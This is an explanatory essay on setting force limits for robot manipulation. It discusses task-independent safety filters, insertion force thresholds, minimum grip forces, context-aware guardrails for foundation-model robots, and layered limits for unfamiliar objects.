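Someone has to choose a force limit before the robot moves, and it would be convenient to choose it once, whatever the task. The case for doing so can rest on three separate claims. The strongest is that one number suits every task. A weaker claim is that the limit depends on the person, object or robot it protects, but not on the robot's goal. The third is that the robot can still reach its goal while obeying the limit. The second claim can hold without the third, since a limit for a plastic cup might depend only on the cup and still make it impossible to clear the shelf around it.

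### One number for every task

No single force limit works for both the vehicle charger and the plastic cup. Plugging in the charger takes about 160 N, and a limit that high would let the robot crush the cup. The cup's 26 N threshold would be too low for plugging in the charger.

A single force limit can be too coarse even within one task. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes limits that apply only to one region or phase, and rules such as a maximum of 5 N on a cable or no pressing on a painted surface. A robot that clips a cable into a painted door panel would need both of these rules, plus a higher limit for the clip. A force reading at the wrist does not show whether the cable, the panel or the clip is taking the load.

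Researchers also disagree about which quantity to restrict. The survey collects definitions of safety based on contact force, energy, stability, physical constraints, statistical risk, human standards and the meaning of the task. Each needs a different input, such as a budget in joules for energy or an acceptable probability of damage for risk. The same contact can satisfy one definition and violate another. For example, a steady push against a wall uses none of an energy tank's budget but can still exceed a force limit.

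Zhang and colleagues distinguish semantic safety (choosing a harmless plan) from physical contact safety (keeping force, impulse, speed and contact region within limits). A sensible plan can still produce dangerous contact, and a controller that limits contact can keep a poor plan from causing physical harm. They say that current VLAs contribute to the plan, but that safe contact still depends on the compliant controller or filter underneath.

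### The gap between enough force and too much

A maximum force is workable only if it lies between two other forces:

F_task < F_limit < F_damage

F_task is the largest force the task needs, and F_damage is the smallest force that causes unacceptable damage. The force limit needs some margin below F_damage, because the force keeps rising past the limit until the robot responds.

The two-pin plug from the PACE study probably has a workable force limit. When operators could feel the contact, most insertions needed less than 15 N. Suppose the socket breaks at 40 N. (This figure and the other worked examples in this section are illustrative.) A limit of 20 N would allow most insertions. If the force rises by 50 N per second and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to respond once it reaches the limit, the force peaks at 25 N and the socket doesn't break.

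A crowded shelf can make it impossible to set a workable force limit. Suppose the robot can reach the back only by pushing on a plastic cup that cracks at 26 N, with a row of 1 kg jars behind it. Each jar takes about 4 N to slide, so the robot can move six jars with about 24 N. Seven jars need about 27 N, so any limit that lets the robot move them also lets it crack the cup. The robot would have to remove a jar first or find another way in. The cup and the robot are the same in both cases, so this failure can't be predicted from their properties alone.

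F_task also depends on how the robot does the task. A plug that slides in at 10 N when straight might need 30 N when tilted. A 20 N limit blocks the forceful method but allows the gentle one, as a good limit should. The limit helps the robot only if its policy can straighten the plug. Otherwise, the robot presses with up to 20 N until it runs out of time.

### Safe sets that leave out the goal

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* for restrictions that don't depend on the task. They start from a failure set, which contains every state the robot must never enter. For a force restriction, this set might contain all states with a contact force above 30 N.

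To stay out of the failure set, the robot must also avoid states that lead to it inevitably. An arm that is 10 mm from a hard surface and approaching at 25 cm/s exerts no force on it yet. But if the arm can decelerate at no more than 2 m/s², it needs about 16 mm to stop, so it can no longer avoid the impact. The maximal safe set consists of all states from which the robot can stay out of the failure set indefinitely. A perfect switching filter would intervene only when a command would take the robot out of this set.

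Hsu and colleagues conclude that an engineer could design this filter without knowing the task's objectives. The policy's designer could then ignore safety, because no command could take the filtered robot into the failure set. The filter would also leave the best safe way of doing the task available, because it blocks only unsafe commands. If the filter made a goal unreachable, the robot could not have reached that goal without risking failure.

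This argument removes the goal from the filter's design, but someone still has to decide what counts as failure. Zhang and colleagues list vegetable cutting among contact-rich tasks, and a robot has to damage the vegetable to succeed at it. Cracking an egg and tearing open a packet also require damage. A robot slicing a tomato therefore needs different limits from one packing it, and in general a limit for the object being worked on can't ignore the goal. A limit can more safely ignore the goal for everything else within reach, such as the table, the neighbouring objects and the arm itself, because the robot should leave these intact in almost any task. Even then, the robot has to know which object it should work on.

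The task also matters when engineers build a real filter. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that computing the perfect filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest. The standard numerical method handles at most six continuous state variables, while a seven-joint arm has 14 for its joint positions and speeds alone. Engineers therefore use a smaller safe set, which excludes some safe states.

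It is hard to find a safe set large enough for the robot to do its job. Small safe sets are easy to find, and Beaudin and colleagues point out that a robot standing still would satisfy their collision condition. A set that excludes all contact above 5 N might suit a robot that tidies soft toys, but it would stop another from inserting a plug that requires 10 N of force. Engineers can check whether a reduced set is large enough only if they know roughly what the tasks involve.

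Even a filter that works as intended can prevent the robot from reaching its goal. For example, when the robot was commanded to lift the open bag, the spill filter made it slide the bag along the table instead.

### The same force at success and at failure

In some tasks the robot has to look for a high force instead of avoiding it. In *Vision-Force Admittance Learning for Peg Insertion into a Movable Hole*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that pushes flexible fasteners shaped like Christmas trees into a moving base, as it might on a production line. One type of fastener has eight fins, and each fin produces a peak in the force during insertion.

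The system, called VFAL, updates its commands 125 times per second. It targets zero sideways force and gradually increases the push along the hole until the force reaches a threshold, F_max. The robot then treats the insertion as complete and lifts its hand. If the force exceeds a separate failure threshold, F̂_max, without the peak that indicates the fastener has engaged, the robot moves up and starts again. The paper does not give either threshold in newtons or specify whether they are equal.

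Suppose both are 40 N. After eight peaks, a reading of 40 N means the fastener is fully in. Without any peaks, the same reading probably means its tip is pressing on the panel beside the hole. A simple cut-off at 40 N would end both pushes, which may be enough to protect the arm. But the robot also has to choose between releasing the fastener and trying again, and it can't do that from the force reading alone. As with the Ethernet latch, the choice depends on what pattern of force to expect.

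When the base moved along one line, VFAL succeeded in all ten insertions, and a controller that used only force succeeded in six. When the base moved in three dimensions, VFAL succeeded in eight of ten and the force-only controller in one. These counts exclude trials that failed before the fastener reached the hole. The team demonstrates the recovery behaviour but does not report how often the missing-peak rule identified failures correctly. A trial counted as a success only if at most one fin remained outside the hole, so reaching F_max did not prove success.

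The force restriction in VFAL is also directional. If the published figures are in newtons, the typical sideways force in successful trials on the three-dimensional base was about 3 N, compared with 10 N when the robot used vision alone, though the vision figure comes from only two successful trials. Still, a high limit along the hole and a low one across it make sense for insertion, and setting them requires knowing which way the hole points.

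### When too little force is unsafe

Reducing the force may seem like the cautious response to any problem, but a robot that is holding something also needs a minimum force. If two fingers pinch an object from opposite sides, friction supports it only if each finger presses with at least:

F_min = mg / 2μ

Here m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. A 0.5 kg cup with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs 6.1 N from each finger. If the cup dents at 12 N, the robot can hold it safely with any force between 6.1 N and 12 N per finger. If the cup is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, the minimum rises to 12.3 N, and two fingers can't hold the cup without denting it.

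Allowing for uncertainty can also leave no permitted grip force. For the dry cup, a 3 N safety margin at each end of the range raises the minimum to 9.1 N and lowers the maximum to 9 N.

The filter in *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* enforces both limits and can stop the robot hand without making it let go of the object. The hand's motor command is the sum of separate terms for holding, moving and turning the object. The filter can cut only the moving and turning terms to zero, so the hand keeps its grip even when the filter intervenes fully.

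This hand never dropped an object while learning to turn objects. A policy that learned the whole skill from scratch dropped objects 3,138 times, and another dropped them 1,282 times even with gravity switched off. The comparison shows the benefit of the whole design, because the policies that learned from scratch had neither the holding controller nor the filter. All the tests were in simulation and began with the fingertips already touching the object.

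The minimum grip force depends mainly on the object's weight, its friction and how fast the robot accelerates it. The goal matters when the robot has to let go. During a handover, the grip force must fall to zero once the person has taken the object, so a permanent minimum would make the robot hold on.

### Context and goal

The strongest objection to fixed restrictions comes from research on robots controlled by large pretrained models. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that such robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. George Pappas, one of the researchers, explains in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that the tilt, flow rate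 and path can be identical in both cases. A monitor that checks only the arm's motion therefore can't distinguish them.

Robey explains in the Penn Engineering article that older robots could often just shut down at predefined limits, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. A robot that accepts open-ended instructions in a home encounters far more combinations of objects, people and requests. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety filters cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous.

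The effect of a force also depends on the tool. If a robot touches someone with 15 N through a 100 mm² pad, the average pressure is 0.15 N/mm². The same force through a 1 mm² screwdriver tip produces 15 N/mm². A force limit that ignores the tool will therefore be either too strict for the pad or too loose for the screwdriver.

But a restriction can depend on context without depending on the robot's goal. Hot water burns a hand whatever the robot was trying to do, so a rule against pouring it on people doesn't need to mention the task. The argument from context therefore rules out a single numerical limit for every situation, but not restrictions based on what the robot is holding and touching. The tomato is a harder case for such restrictions because only the goal determines whether cutting it counts as damage.

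A robot also has to recognise the context before it can apply the right restriction, and it may fail to do so in the same unfamiliar scenes that lead to unplanned corrective motions. For example, even a perfectly worded rule about hands will not help if the robot cannot see a hand behind a mug.

The online post *open questions in physical ai safety* describes force limits as well handled by existing methods and mostly independent of the model in charge. The second point is sound, since a limit on target distance works the same way under any policy. But the limit still depends on the task, because someone has to choose the distance, and a distance that suits a plug may be too short for a vehicle charger.

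### Learning the limit through practice

If the right force depends on the goal, the phase and the direction, a robot may learn it better from practice than from a written rule. For example, a robot can discover over thousands of attempts how much force a half-aligned buckle needs, which no data sheet lists. FORGE's policies learned to moderate their force in this way.

The in-grasp study shows why a learned limit is risky by itself. In one test, the researchers replaced the filter with a penalty in the training reward. The policy quickly reached about 33 successes in a row, compared with 44 for the filtered version, but then its performance collapsed. A larger penalty for drops reduced drops but did not prevent the collapse.

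The policies trained with penalties briefly released the object and caught it again, or changed their grip in unstable ways. These moves did not always make the object fall immediately, so the reward did not discourage them enough. A hard minimum on each fingertip's force prevents them.

Learning was still useful within the hard limits. On four objects, including a tuna can and a mustard bottle, the learned policy turned the object to between 39 and 81 percent more consecutive targets than the same controller with fixed settings. The engineers set the permitted range of force, and the policy learned good values within it through practice.

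### Three limits, one inside another

A layered specification could combine these approaches. A fixed maximum force would protect people and the robot, a lower maximum would protect the particular object, and a range with both a minimum and a maximum would suit the task.

| Restriction | Who could supply it | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outer maximum | The integrator, from safety standards and the arm's specifications | A task needs more force than it allows |
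| Object maximum | The manufacturer, damage tests or a model's estimate | The robot misidentifies the object |
| Task range | Data sheets, demonstrations or practice | The contact is unlike those in the data |

Plugging in the vehicle charger exceeds the outer layer of force restrictions, because it takes more than the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows on a trapped hand. The robot's operators would therefore have to keep people out of reach during that task.

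Hsu and colleagues describe the operational design domain, a stated set of conditions under which a system has to work safely. An outer force limit can stay fixed if this domain excludes every task that needs more force. The integrator then needs to know the range of tasks the robot might do, but not what it is doing at a given moment.

The layers can also offer different levels of assurance. Hsu and colleagues accept a small probability of failure when the stakes are limited and favour worst-case guarantees when the stakes are high. An engineer could accept that the robot will occasionally break a cup, but require a worst-case guarantee that it won't injure a trapped hand.

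The object limit is the hardest to supply in an open-ended setting. One approach is to have a language model turn general rules into specific ones for the scene. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely* describes RoboGuard, which does this and then enforces the rules as the robot acts. But Zhang and colleagues warn that current models still misjudge restrictions on force, region and tolerance in physically complex contacts.

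Layers of force limits give much less protection when their values come from the same source. Suppose a model mistakes a glass vase for a steel one and sets the object limit at 60 N instead of 15 N. If the task range is 4 to 8 N and comes from demonstrations, the task range still protects the vase. But if the same model estimated the task range from the same image, both values may be wrong.

Kim and colleagues want to separate safety enforcement from the pretrained model so that the model's uncertainty can't affect safety. This is good advice for enforcing a force limit, but it doesn't correct a bad limit. A separate filter that perfectly enforces a 60 N limit will still let the robot break a vase that can't withstand that force.

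The layers also have to apply to the right contacts. A wrist sensor cannot measure how hard two fingers squeeze a cup, because their forces cancel at the wrist, like the opposing pushes in the cabinet. Protecting the cup therefore requires a sensor in the fingers or a reliable estimate of the grip force.

Sometimes the layers conflict. The wet cup needs a grip of 12.3 N but dents at 12 N, so a robot that stayed below 12 N would drop it. Kim and colleagues propose a gate that screens plans and sends rejected ones back for replanning. This could catch the conflict before the robot lifts the cup, and the new plan might use a third finger or support the cup from below. If the cup becomes wet after the robot has lifted it, accepting a small dent while lowering it may be better than dropping it.

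### When nobody has described the object

For an unfamiliar object, the outer limit still applies, but nobody has supplied the object limit. The robot could use a low default, such as 5 N. That would let it push a 1 kg jar aside, but not insert a plug that needs 10 N. If it can't finish within the default, it should stop and ask for help, because a delay is less serious than breaking an object that may be impossible to replace.

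Raising the force limit after each failed attempt, as FORGE did with the buckle, is reasonable when engineers know that the part can withstand the highest limit. An unknown object may crack before there is any other sign that the force is too high.

Gentle probing can show a robot how stiff an object is, but not whether it is brittle. If a glass ornament and a steel block both have a contact stiffness of 20,000 N/m, a press of 1 N compresses each by 0.05 mm. A camera may help the robot recognise glass, although paint or packaging can hide the material.

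When a robot picks up an unknown object, the minimum grip force is also unknown. The robot could begin with a light grip and tighten it until the object stops slipping, up to the default maximum. It should first lift the object only a few millimetres, so that a drop would do little harm, and set it down if it still slips.
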